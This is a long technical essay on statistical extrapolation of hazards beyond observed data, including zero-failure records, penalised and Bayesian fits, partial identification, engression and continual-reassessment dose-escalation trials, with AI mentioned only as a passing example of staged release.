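Extrapolations along a covariate can rarely be tested properly, because units at the target value may never exist. It is easier to test extrapolations in time, because an analyst can fit a model to the earlier years of old records and compare its predictions with what happened later.

Gray, Sullivan and colleagues (*Extrapolation of survival curves using standard parametric models*, 2021) did this for people with advanced breast, colorectal, pancreatic and two kinds of lung cancer. They divided the patients in an American cancer registry into 15 groups by cancer and age, the smallest with 5,407 people. They cut off each group's follow-up at three points, when 50%, 35% and 20% of the patients were still alive, which gave 45 data sets. They fitted six standard models and three kinds of spline to each data set and extrapolated to ten years after diagnosis.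 They counted a prediction as accurate if it came within one month of the average time lived over the ten years and within one percentage point of the share of patients still alive at the end.

The standard model with the lowest AIC predicted accurately in 7 of the 45 data sets, and the spline with the lowest AIC did so in 20. The groups were too large for sampling error to explain much of the inaccuracy, and the models fitted the visible years well, so most of the error arose in the hidden years. When Gray and colleagues gave the splines all ten years of data, every spline was accurate for all 15 groups.

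The splines' flexibility helped them follow the hazard in the early years, but past the last knot each spline follows a fixed rule. The two most successful kinds become the log-logistic and log-normal models, whose hazards eventually fall. That happened to suit these cancers, because the hazard fell in the long run in all 15 groups. The splines' better record therefore does not show that flexible models extrapolate well in general. For the youngest patients with small cell lung cancer, the hazard was still rising when follow-up stopped with 35% of them alive. Several models, including the third kind of spline, continued the rise, but the actual hazard soon began to fall.

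A model whose hazard has the wrong shape can also predict accurately. In that group, the constant-hazard and Weibull models gave some of the most accurate predictions of average survival. Their hazards were too high at first, then too low, then too high again, and the errors cancelled out. A single successful prediction is therefore modest evidence that a model has the right shape.

Gray and colleagues also tried choosing a model by eye. Each author looked separately at plots of the visible data with all the extrapolated curves, and they often picked different models. They had no clinical advice or long-term data from outside the registry, though they think both should inform such a choice in practice.

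They describe two earlier checks of survival predictions for immunotherapy, where some patients may survive for a very long time. Bullement and colleagues fitted models to up to four years of trial data, compared the predictions with six years of data, and found that models which allow for cured patients predicted noticeably better. Ouwens and colleagues fitted models to up to two years of data and compared the predictions with three. Their splines predicted survival over that period as well as any of the other models. Estimates from their cure models ranged from 0% to 23% for the share of cured patients, and from 1.75 to 5.81 years for the average remaining lifetime. One more year of follow-up was too short to tell which of those estimates was right.

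## When the record contains no failures

All the models compared so far were fitted to records that contained failures. A new drug, a redesigned part or a recently released AI system may have no recorded failures. Dividing failures by exposure then gives a hazard of zero, and the variance formula, D/E², gives zero too, as if failure were impossible. Suppose the units in the invented record had run for the same 10,000 unit-years at each of levels 1, 2 and 3, and none had failed.

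### The upper limit for a constant hazard

An analyst can still work out which hazards are too high to be plausible. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance of no failures in exposure E is exp(−hE), which shrinks as h grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of h at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

exp(−hE) = 0.05

h = −log(0.05) / E = 2.996 / E ≈ 3 / E

For 30,000 unit-years without a failure, the limit is 3/30,000, or 0.1 per 1,000 unit-years. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and usually write it as 3/n, for n patients. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

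*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, gives the example of a hospital that puts 100 low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors, and none comes to harm. The 95% upper confidence limit for the risk is 3%. If the risk were 3%, about one hospital in 20 would still see no harm in 100 patients. The limit does not mean the risk has a 95% probability of being below 3%.

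Quigley and colleagues find the limit too pessimistic for comparing treatments and suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate. They apply it to a hospital that changed its sepsis treatment and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients. They estimate a risk of 0.008, compared with a national rate of 0.01, and interpret the difference as a reduction in risk. But if the change had made no difference, the chance of no preventable deaths among 50 patients would still have been about 60%, so this is very weak evidence of improvement.

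### When the hazard depends on the level

The limit of 0.1 assumes that the hazard is the same at every level. The Cox model drops that assumption, but it can't estimate the slope β without failures. Its partial likelihood has one factor for each failure, so with no failures it equals 1 for every β, and all slopes fit equally well. The Breslow estimate of the baseline hazard jumps only at failure times, so it stays at zero, and the estimated hazard at level 6 is zero whatever β is.

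The log-linear model with a constant hazard over time gives slightly more. Let r be the factor by which the hazard rises with each level. The number of failures to expect over the whole record is

M = 10,000 × h(1) × (1 + r + r²)

and the chance of seeing none is exp(−M). The likelihood depends on the height and slope of the curve only through M, and the 95% limit is M ≤ 3. Since h(6) = h(1) × r⁵, the limit at level 6 for a given r is

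h(6) ≤ 3r⁵ / (10,000 × (1 + r + r²))

The table shows this limit for several slopes, in failures per 1,000 unit-years.

| Rise in hazard per level | Limit at level 3 | Limit at level 6 | Limit at level 6 with ten times the exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Doubles | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Fivefold | 0.24 | 30 | 3 |
| Tenfold | 0.27 | 270 | 27 |
| Hundredfold | 0.30 | about 300,000 | about 30,000 |

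At level 3 the slope has little effect on the limit, which cannot exceed the 0.3 obtained from that level's 10,000 unit-years alone. At level 6 the limit grows without bound, roughly with the cube of r. Running the units ten times as long at the same levels would divide every limit by ten, but at level 6 the limit for a tenfold slope would still be about 200 times the limit for a doubling slope. The limit at level 6 is finite only if r has an upper bound from outside the record.

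Extrapolating to milder conditions is easier. *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, a set of NASA slides (Chen, 2023), considers a standard test in which 45 electronic parts run for 1,000 hours at 125°C without a failure. Those 5.1 unit-years give a limit of 0.58 failures per unit-year at 125°C. To convert this to a limit at 55°C, an engineer has to assume an activation energy, which sets how strongly heat speeds up failure. The limit falls to 0.09 with the slides' value of 0.3 electronvolts, and to about 0.007 with 0.7. An engineer who knows only that cooler parts fail no more often can still use 0.58 as the limit at 55°C, but someone extrapolating up from level 3 to level 6 has no such fallback.

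Software may give no warning that the record is too thin for the model. Geyer (2009), in *Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession*, describes models whose best estimate lies at infinity, which programs often fail to detect. For the clean record, the intercept of the log hazard runs off to minus infinity. Geyer's solution is a one-sided limit, set where the observed data would have had a probability of 0.05. (*Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) applies one-sided limits of this kind to a model with 781 parameters.)

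In one of Geyer's examples, 16 of the 128 cells in a table of counts have an estimated mean of zero. Their upper limits range from 0.07 to 0.42 and add up to 3.0. The zeros limit only the total, and the model divides that total among the cells. In the hazard model, the slope determines this division. Level 6 has no exposure, so it adds nothing to the total, and a limit on the total does not directly restrict its hazard.

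### Penalised fits

A common remedy for infinite estimates is a penalty devised by the statistician David Firth. The analyst maximises

log L + ½ log |I|

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data would determine the parameters. It shrinks to zero as the parameters run off to infinity, so the penalty holds them back. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that the penalised estimates are always finite in logistic regression, provided that no covariate duplicates the others.

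The Philadelphia 76ers, a basketball team that had lost all 17 of its games, illustrate the problem. The ordinary estimate of the team's strength relative to San Antonio is minus infinity. The software printed −19.24 with a standard error of 845, so a routine test gave no evidence that the team was weaker than San Antonio, which had won 13 of 17. The penalised estimate and its standard error are both finite. However, every game in that league had a winner, so there were plenty of wins to compare with, whereas the invented record now has no failures at any level.

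Firth's penalty does not help the Cox model when the record contains no failures. The penalty depends on the logarithm of the information about β. That information is a sum over failures, so without any it is zero for every β, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The manual for Heinze, Ploner and colleagues' *Cox Regression with Firth's Penalized Likelihood* describes a problem in which the unit with the highest covariate value fails at every event time, which requires some failures. Wu, Mundt and Qian (2025), in *Using threshold Cox models to estimate change points in exposure-response relationships*, used the penalty in a study of silicosis, a lung disease, where fewer than 1% of workers were diagnosed. In their simulations with 98% of 10,000 units censored, some penalised fits still did not converge, even with about 200 failures.

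In the log-linear model with a constant hazard, the penalised fit does return a number. Köll, Kosmidis and colleagues (2021), in *Bias reduction as a remedy to the consequences of infinite estimates*, give the equations it solves, which for this record are

Σ(dᵢ + kᵢ/2 − μᵢ) = 0 and Σ(dᵢ + kᵢ/2 − μᵢ)xᵢ = 0

Here dᵢ is the number of failures at level i, μᵢ is the expected number, and kᵢ is the leverage of that level in the fitted model. The leverages sum to 2, the number of parameters, so when every dᵢ is zero, the expected failures sum to 1. In effect, the penalty adds one imaginary failure to the record, with about 0.4 of it at level 1, 0.4 at level 3 and the rest at level 2.

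With equal exposures, those fractions give a slope of zero and a hazard of 0.033 per 1,000 unit-years at every level, including level 6. Suppose instead that the same 30,000 unit-years were split into 25,000 at level 1, 4,000 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, again without a failure. The imaginary fractions at levels 1 and 3 are still equal, but level 3 has only one twenty-fifth of level 1's exposure. Its fitted hazard is therefore 25 times as high, so the fitted hazard rises fivefold per level. The estimate at level 6 becomes 45 per 1,000, more than a thousand times the earlier figure, solely because the testers divided their time differently between the levels.

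The usual 95% interval for the equal-exposure fit runs from about 0.000002 to 600 per 1,000 at level 6. Although wide, it excludes the rate of 2,300 per 1,000 that a slope of twentyfold per level would allow. The penalty shrinks very steep slopes, which are what an analyst most needs to know about at level 6. Kosmidis and Firth warn that intervals from penalised fits will always miss the truth if the true parameters are extreme enough. Köll and colleagues simulated a data set with a true coefficient of −10, and the penalised estimate was −5.2 with a standard error of 1.4, so the interval missed the true value. In their wider simulations, with a less extreme coefficient, the penalised intervals did better than the ordinary ones.

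### Bayesian fits

A Bayesian analysis always gives an answer, because it starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the hazard before anyone sees the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior matters when nothing has failed, even without a covariate. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. A uniform prior gives almost the same limit, but other priors that statisticians describe as noninformative can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A prior based on the old agent, which caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, gives 0.11%.

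Winkler and colleagues recommend using such outside knowledge openly instead of choosing an upper limit for safety. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was about 2% if the false-positive rate was set by the rule of three, and about 5% if it was set to the average of their own distribution for that rate. The upper limit seemed cautious but made the illness look less likely. A high limit for the hazard at level 3 can mislead in the same way if it is used as the normal rate when judging whether a failure at level 4 is alarming.

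When the hazard depends on the level, the analyst also needs a prior for the slope. Suppose two analysts believe that the hazard either doubles or rises tenfold with each level. One gives the tenfold slope a probability of 1%, and the other gives it 20%. Both use a flat prior for M, the expected number of failures over the record, and treat M as independent of the slope. The likelihood of seeing no failures is exp(−M) whatever the slope, so after 30,000 unit-years without a failure the two probabilities are still exactly 1% and 20%.

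The first analyst's 95% upper limit at level 6 is 1.5 per 1,000 unit-years, and the second's is 125. If the units had run ten times as long, the limits would be 0.15 and 12.5, which still differ by a factor of more than 80.

Under other priors, a clean record does seem to carry information about the slope. If the second analyst puts the flat prior on the hazard at level 1 instead of on M, the probability of the tenfold slope drops from 20% to 1.6%, and the limit at level 6 drops from 125 to 1.5. Both drop because, for the same hazard at level 1, the tenfold slope implies about 16 times as many failures as the doubling. If the flat prior is instead on the hazard at level 6, the probability rises to 98% and the limit to about 270. A longer clean record would not change any of these probabilities. An analyst who reports a Bayesian estimate at level 6 should therefore state the prior for the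 slope and the level at which the prior for the height applies.

### What a clean record rules out

Years of operation without a failure are strong evidence about the hazard at the covariate levels where the units ran. At 95% confidence, such a record rules out every hazard curve that implies more than three expected failures over the observed exposures. The log-linear curve fitted to the original record implies 140, and if it were correct, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 10⁶¹.

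If the hazard never falls as the level rises, the record with no failures also gives upper limits on the hazard of 0.1 per 1,000 at level 1, 0.15 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 3. These limits hold without assuming a functional form.

For level 6, a record without failures can rule out only combinations of hazard and slope. In the log-linear model, a hazard of 64 per 1,000 is compatible with the record only if the hazard rises at least 6.3-fold with each level. Ten times the exposure would raise that minimum to about 13-fold. Whether such a steep rise is believable depends on outside knowledge, such as the physics of the failure or experience with similar units.

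Without the log-linear form, even these combinations are possible. A hazard that is zero up to level 3 and large from level 4 onwards would always produce a record with no failures. Some drugs have shown this pattern, causing no serious harm at lower doses but severe harm at a higher one.

Running units longer at levels 1 to 3 is also an inefficient way to lower the limit. Reducing it from 270 to 1.4 per 1,000 for a tenfold slope would take about 6 million failure-free unit-years at those levels. About 2,200 failure-free unit-years at level 6 would give the same limit without any assumption about the slope.

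## Bounding the hazard with stated assumptions

An analyst with no good reason to prefer one curve can still calculate an interval of hazards at level 6 that fit both the record and a few assumptions that others can inspect. For example, Lavine assumed little more than that cold never makes damage less likely, and got a range of 0.33 to 1 for O-ring damage at 31°F.

Economists call this partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if unlimited data, together with the assumptions, would only narrow it to a set of values, and point-identified if that set contains a single value. Charles Manski has developed the approach since 1990. In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, he restates its guiding principle, the Law of Decreasing Credibility, that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Analysts who follow him start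 with weak assumptions and add stronger ones in turn, a practice that *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls the pillar of the approach.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls the starting point agnostic analysis, which is the most credible approach because it assumes the least. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) describes a simple version for populations that are only partly observed, which fills in the missing outcomes first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. Suppose that next year a fleet will have 30% of its units at each of the observed levels 1, 2 and 3, and 10% at the unobserved level 6. About 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of the units at levels 1, 2 and 3 will fail within the year, while anywhere from none to all of the units at level 6 could fail. Between 0.4% and 10.4% of the fleet will therefore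 fail. That range may be enough for ordering spare units, but it does not narrow the possible values of the hazard at level 6.

### From weak assumptions to strong ones

The calculations below ignore sampling error and treat the rates of 2, 4 and 8 per 1,000 unit-years as exact.

Monotonicity is the assumption that the hazard never falls as the level rises. It implies that the hazard at level 6 is at least 8, but it gives no upper bound.

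A slope limit caps the factor by which the hazard can rise from one level to the next. Level 6 is three steps above level 3, so a cap of c gives

h(6) ≤ 8 × c³

If the hazard can at most double per level, the upper bound is 64. If it can triple, the bound is 216.

A slope limit can also bound the hazard without assuming monotonicity. If the hazard can at most double or halve at each step, the interval is 1 to 64, the same 64-fold limit that King and Zeng's bound gave from level 3. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) compare slope limits with other assumptions in *Engression*. Straight lines that agree within the observed range must also agree beyond it, while curves assumed only to be monotone can agree within that range and differ by any amount outside it.

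A curvature limit restricts how quickly the slope can change. In the record, the hazard grew by a factor of 2 at each of two steps. Suppose each later factor must be between the previous one divided by 1.25 and the previous one multiplied by 1.25. The next three factors could then be as high as 2.5, 3.1 and 3.9, or as low as 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02. Starting from a hazard of 8, this limit alone puts the hazard three levels later between 17 and 244. If the hazard can also no more than triple per level, the second and third factors are capped at 3, and the upper bound falls to 8 × 2.5 × 3 × 3 = 180.

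| Assumptions | Hazard at level 6, per 1,000 unit-years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 or more |
| Never falls | 8 or more |
| Never falls, at most triples per level | 8 to 216 |
| The same, with the curvature limit of 1.25 | 17 to 180 |
| Never falls, at most doubles per level | 8 to 64 |
| The same, with the curvature limit of 1.25 | 17 to 64 |
| Log-linear | 64 |

The curvature limit mainly raises the lower bound, because a hazard that has been doubling can no longer level off immediately. A looser limit of 1.5 has very little effect. With the tripling cap, it gives an interval of 11 to 216.

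The doubling cap is suspect because it makes the log-linear estimate the worst case. An analyst who chose it because the record shows a doubling has assumed that the hazard's proportional growth does not speed up above level 3. Sampling error matters less here than the choice of cap. Using the 95% interval at level 3 (6.2–9.8) widens the bounds from 8–64 to only about 6–78.

Manski and John Pepper proposed caps of this kind to replace assumptions of exact equality. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) explains their motive: researchers often call an exact assumption an approximation without stating how close it is. A cap on how much the hazard can differ between two covariate values makes this explicit. The paper also warns that several tight caps together may leave no possible value. Suppose one engineer is sure that the hazard rises by at most half per level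 above level 3, which limits it to 27 at level 6, and another is sure that it is at least 30 there. At least one of them is wrong, and the empty interval reveals the conflict before anyone relies on either opinion.

### What could support each limit, and what could break it

The evidence for these assumptions has to come from outside the record. Obradovic (2025) faces the same problem when estimating long-term effects from short-term experiments. He makes two assumptions that restrict how early outcomes can lead to later ones, and that economic theory or intuition may justify. He then computes sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and assumptions allow. For Head Start, an American preschool programme, he finds lasting effects on education, employment and crime, but smaller than earlier sibling comparisons suggested.

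The best support for monotonicity is a known mechanism. Before the Challenger launch, Morton Thiokol compressed O-rings in a laboratory and measured how quickly they sprang back when released. At 75°F the rubber lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. These tests gave engineers a reason to expect colder joints to seal worse, even without launch data. But a hazard can fall as the level rises if something else changes too. Operators may inspect high-level units more often, or heat may dry out the moisture that causes faults in cool electronics. In such cases 8 is no longer a safe lower bound.

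The value for a slope limit could come from an older design that ran over a wider range, or from the chemistry of the failure, as with the activation energies in accelerated tests. The limit no longer holds past a threshold, such as the temperature at which solder melts or the dose above which the liver can't clear a drug. A new failure mechanism can also invalidate the limit, with less warning. Suppose a second cause accounts for one of the 80 failures at level 3, or 0.1 per 1,000 unit-years, but becomes ten times as common with each level. At level 6 it contributes 100 per 1,000, more than the original mechanism would if it kept doubling. Yet the total rates at levels 1 to 3 would look almost perfectly log-linear. An analyst has a better chance of noticing the second mechanism by sorting the 80 failures by cause and investigating the one that differs.

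Saturation, where the hazard stops rising, is compatible with monotonicity and a slope limit but can violate the curvature limit. If the hazard levelled off just above level 3, it would still be 8 at level 6, well below the minimum of 17 implied by the curvature limit. The record gives little support for a tight curvature limit. With 20, 40 and 80 failures, the 95% interval for the ratio between the second step's factor and the first runs from 0.45 to 2.2, so even inside the observed range the factor may have changed by far more than the limit of 1.25 allows.

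### Taking the limits from the data

Pfister and Bühlmann propose a rule for setting the limits: outside the data, the curve's slope is never more extreme than it is somewhere inside. Let m and M be the smallest and largest slopes of a curve g in the observed range. For a target above the range, every observed point x₀ then gives a valid pair of bounds:

g(x₀) + m(x* − x₀) ≤ g(x*) ≤ g(x₀) + M(x* − x₀)

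The method keeps the highest of the lower bounds and the lowest of the upper bounds. A second-order version applies the same rule to curvature instead of slope. If an analyst wants a single prediction, the midpoint of the bounds minimises the worst-case squared error under the assumption.

The analyst still has to choose a scale, even though the rule seems to remove the need to choose a cap. The invented record has only three levels, so the analyst has to use the steps between them in place of slopes.

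| What stays within its observed range | Hazard at level 6, per 1,000 unit-years |
| --- | --- |
| Slope of the log hazard | 64 |
| Slope of the hazard | 14 to 20 |
| Curvature of the hazard | 32 |

On the log scale, the hazard rises by log 2 at both observed steps, so the lower and upper bounds after three more steps are both 64. On the ordinary scale, it rises by 2 and then by 4, so three more steps add between 6 and 12, giving a hazard between 14 and 20. Under the curvature version, the steps keep growing by 2, so the next three are 6, 8 and 10, and the hazard reaches 32. All three rows assume that the hazard behaves no more extremely outside the data than within it, yet none of the results overlap. Two of them are single numbers because the bounds coincide when the data look perfectly regular, and an analyst could mistake that for certainty.

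Pfister and Bühlmann tested their method on two real data sets, one predicting the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area and the other predicting the age of abalone from measurements such as shell length. They sorted each data set by one predictor, cut it into eight slices, and predicted each slice from the other seven. In some slices, ordinary 80% prediction intervals contained too few of the held-out values. The adjusted intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide. This is encouraging, but six of the eight slices were gaps in the middle of the range, where prediction is easier than it is three levels past the last data. Pfister and Bühlmann also ran simulations, but they chose curves that satisfied their assumption, so the simulations test the software and not the assumption, which they call uncheckable.

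Guaranteed bounds can also be too wide to use. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) examines two worst-case bounds on the error of polynomial fits outside their training region. Both grow exponentially with the polynomial's degree and exceed the actual errors by many orders of magnitude. A third bound, which uses more detail about the training and extrapolation regions, is far tighter. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) replaces an overly conservative bound with a provably tighter one. Its guarantees hold only if the true curve belongs to a set that the analyst has already certified, so the analyst must still justify that set.

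### Engression

Engression gets information about the region beyond the data from the noise inside it. Most regression models add noise to the outcome, Y = g(X) + η. Engression assumes that the noise enters before the curve acts:

Y = g(X + η)

Suppose a thermostat set to level 3 actually holds units anywhere between 2.5 and 3.5. The spread of outcomes at that setting then contains information about g up to level 3.5. To extract it, the software has to fit the whole distribution of outcomes at each setting, not just the average. Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the noise enters this way, and g is nonlinear and always rises or always falls, engression recovers g up to the highest setting plus the largest value of the noise, which is 3.5 in this example. It could recover g at level 6 only if some units set to level 3 were actually running at level 6.

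The engression paper also considers the case where noise is added after the curve is applied, not before. If the curve is quadratic and observed at only two covariate values, engression fits a straight line. A straight line is a tolerable default for many purposes, but it gives no protection against underestimating a hazard that accelerates.

For their main test, Shen and Meinshausen took pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. They trained each method on the lower or upper part of one variable's range and predicted the other variable over the rest, which gave 590 combinations of data set and cut-off. They chose the settings for the two neural-network methods by cross-validation. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above that of the best method for the same combination.

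| Method | More than 30% above the best | More than double the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engression | 12% | 3% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Neural network, least squares | 41% | 25% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% | 28% |

Linear regression beat both the forest and the ordinary neural network, perhaps because, as Shen and Meinshausen suggest, many real relationships are close to straight just outside the data. Survival records are also a problem for engression as published, because it compares its predictions with an observed outcome for every unit. If the units in the invented record each ran for a year, more than 99% of them are censored.

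*Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) later built engression into a simulator for causal studies. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) extend it in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* to predict the effect of combinations, such as two drugs taken together, from data in which only one covariate is active at a time. Their proof covers new combinations only when each value lies inside its observed range. The method could therefore help with untried mixtures of stresses, but not with level 6. The proof also assumes that the interaction part of the model rises or falls steadily with the noise. Šola and colleagues note that neither their software nor the original engression program enforces all the assumptions behind the proofs.

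### Adding a model from outside

If the data are uninformative at the target, the shape of the curve can come from other evidence. Synthesis estimators do this for structural positivity violations. They fit a statistical model where there are data, use a mathematical model built from outside evidence where there are none, and average the two, weighting each by the share of the population in its region. *Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for a binary covariate and illustrated it with the uptake of testing for sexually transmitted infections. Zivich and colleagues then extended it to continuous covariates.

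In the log-linear model, the outside evidence would enter as a change s in the slope above level 3:

log h(x) = a + bx + s(x − 3)

Ordinary extrapolation is the special case in which the analyst is certain that s is zero. Zivich and colleagues argue that this certainty also needs evidence, in response to people who avoid outside models because the evidence for them is weak. If s can be anything from −log 2 to log 1.5, the hazard at level 6 is between 8 and 216, the same interval as under monotonicity with a tripling cap.

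Their worked example concerns women with HIV in the 1990s, and the extra benefit of taking two drugs instead of one. The outcome is the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per cubic millimetre of blood after 20 weeks. The women in the trial had starting counts of 124 to 771, but in the target population 20% had lower counts and 9% had higher ones. Inside the range, the estimated benefit was 78 cells. From drug studies of the period, Zivich and colleagues judged that the benefit was between −20 and 150 for women below the range and between −20 and 100 for those above it. The bounds for the whole population are then approximately

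0.71 × 78 + 0.29 × (−20) ≈ 50

0.71 × 78 + 0.20 × 150 + 0.09 × 100 ≈ 94

Allowing for sampling error widened this range to 23–120. Plain extrapolation gave 51, with an interval from −47 to 150, which did not rule out harm.

They also ran simulations in which the true relationship changed slope outside the data. The 95% intervals from extrapolation contained the truth in only 7% of runs, compared with about 95% for the synthesis estimators. However, the outside information came from 2,000 simulated patients drawn from the target population itself, so it was right on average, which real outside information may not be. A more realistic version allowed a range of slope changes centred on zero. Its estimates were as biased as those from extrapolation, but its intervals were more than twice as wide and contained the truth in 95% of runs, because the chosen range included the true changes.

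Experts can also supply s, or the hazard itself. Jackson converts an expert's opinion about survival into equivalent data. If an engineer's belief about one-year survival at level 6 follows a Beta(19, 1) distribution, with a mean of 95%, the method treats it as data on 20 units, of which 19 survived the year. Jackson uses the method for later times, but the same arithmetic works at a new covariate value. A critic can then ask whether the engineer knows as much as a test of 20 units would show.

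An expert can also narrow a bound without supplying a number. Manski (2018) considers doctors who know more about a patient than the published risk figures include. In the invented record, about 0.8% of units at level 3 fail within a year. If a tenth of those units have a special coating, the failure rate among coated units could be anything from 0 to 8%, because anywhere from none to all of the failed units may have had the coating. An expert who is sure only that the coating does not reduce failures can raise the lower bound to 0.8%.

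Known mechanisms can show which part of the hazard a cap should apply to. One of the structures in Jackson's software splits the hazard into known background and excess parts. Suppose 1 failure per 1,000 unit-years has nothing to do with the level. The excess hazards are then 1, 3 and 7. The excess tripled at the first step, so a doubling cap on it would contradict the data. A tripling cap on the excess gives an upper bound of 190 at level 6 instead of 216.

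### The extrapolator's circle

All these methods need some knowledge of the target, which raises a problem that philosophers of science have discussed mainly in connection with animal experiments. To apply a result from rats to people, a scientist has to know that people resemble rats in the relevant ways. But a scientist who had studied people closely enough to know that might not need the rat experiment. Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

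Steel replies that comparing mechanisms can require much less knowledge of the target than measuring the final effect there. He calls the method comparative process tracing. Scientists work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the animal, then compare the animal with people only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. The later steps are especially useful to compare, because an earlier difference matters only if it changes what comes after.

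One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. The liver turns it into a compound that damages DNA, and mice neutralise that compound much faster than rats do. Researchers can measure this step in human liver tissue without exposing anyone to aflatoxin, and people resemble rats more than mice in this respect.

For a hazard at level 6, the equivalent is to test materials or single parts under level 6 conditions and measure something that comes before failure, such as wear or leakage. Suppose every failure at levels 1 to 3 began with a worn seal, and bench tests show that seals wear about twice as fast with each increase in level, up to level 6. That supports a doubling cap only for failures that begin with worn seals, and only if the hazard rises in proportion to wear.

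Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected in 2013 that knowledge of mechanisms is often too incomplete for this purpose. In a well-known example from medicine, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because these beats are a warning sign of sudden death. Doctors were already using the drugs when a large trial in the late 1980s compared two of them with a placebo. Both drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more of the patients who took them died than of those who took the placebo.

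Partial identification also relies on assumptions about unobserved levels, since even a generous cap is a claim about them. But a weaker claim takes less knowledge to defend. An engineer who knows only that seals wear faster at higher levels, and that faster wear never makes a unit safer, can justify a lower bound of 8 on the hazard from seal wear. To justify a single estimate of 64, the engineer would need to know how much faster the seals wear, how wear leads to failure, and that nothing else goes wrong.

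## Extending the observed range in steps: first-in-human drug trials and staged AI release

The bounds for level 6 are wide because nobody has run units above level 3. Running some at level 4 would put the target two levels above the data instead of three. Suppose 10,000 unit-years at level 4 produced 160 failures, or 16 per 1,000. If the hazard never falls and at most triples per level, the bounds at level 6 would narrow from 8–216 to 16–144. The log-linear model's 95% interval would narrow from 28–147 to 45–91. The new count would also be evidence against the power law and the straight line, which predicted about 112 and 103 failures at level 4.

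Testing at level 6 straight away would give an answer sooner but could cause more failures. Under the same tripling cap, the expected number of failures in 1,000 unit-years could be as high as 216 at level 6, compared with 24 at level 4.

For decades, first-in-human drug trials have extended the observed dose range in steps. Each increase gives volunteers a dose that nobody has received before, so the investigators have to decide how far the results from lower doses support it.

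### The continual reassessment method

Early cancer trials look for the dose at which a chosen share of patients, such as 25%, have a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect too severe to allow a higher dose. This share is a hazard per patient, as the Challenger figures were hazards per launch. The traditional 3 + 3 rule treats three patients at a time. If none has a toxicity, the dose goes up; if one does, three more patients get the same dose; if two do, escalation stops. The rule uses only the results at the current dose. The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, instead fits a curve of toxicity risk against dose. It re-analyses all the data gathered so far, as *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* explains.

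1. Before the trial, investigators guess the probability of toxicity at each dose, p₁ < p₂ < … < p_K. *A nonparametric Bayesian continual reassessment method in single-agent dose-finding studies* calls this guess the skeleton.
2. They choose a rising curve with one adjustable parameter. A common choice raises every guess to the same power a, so the probability at dose k is p_k^a. Values of a below 1 make every dose more toxic than the guess, and values above 1 make every dose safer. They also choose a prior for a.
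3. They treat a small group, called a cohort, and multiply the prior probability of each value of a by the probability of the cohort's results under that value.
4. They work out the average toxicity at each dose, and the next cohort gets the dose closest to the target.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until a preset stopping point, such as six patients treated at the same dose.

Suppose there are five doses, the skeleton is 4%, 9%, 16%, 25% and 36%, and a is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2. (Real trials use a continuous prior.) The most toxic curve, with a at 0.5, then gives 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The first three patients take dose 1 and none has a toxicity. The probability of this result is 0.80³ = 0.512 under the most toxic curve, 0.96³ = 0.885 under the skeleton itself, and 0.9984³ = 0.995 under the safest curve. Dividing each by their sum gives the updated probabilities, 0.214, 0.370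 and 0.416. The estimated toxicity at dose 4 is now

0.214 × 0.50 + 0.370 × 0.25 + 0.416 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.23

This is closer to 25% than the estimate for any other dose, so the basic method would move the next patients from dose 1 to dose 4 based on data from three people. Investigators therefore usually add a rule against skipping doses, which here limits the next cohort to dose 2. The table shows the trial through two more cohorts.

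| Results so far | Estimated toxicity at doses 1 to 5 | Closest to 25% | Next dose with both safety rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8%, 13%, 20%, 27%, 36% | Dose 4 | Dose 1 |
| 0 of 3 at dose 1 | 6%, 10%, 16%, 23%, 32% | Dose 4 | Dose 2 |
| Then 0 of 3 at dose 2 | 3%, 7%, 11%, 17%, 26% | Dose 5 | Dose 3 |
| Then 2 of 3 at dose 3 | 12%, 20%, 28%, 38%, 48% | Dose 3 | Dose 2 |

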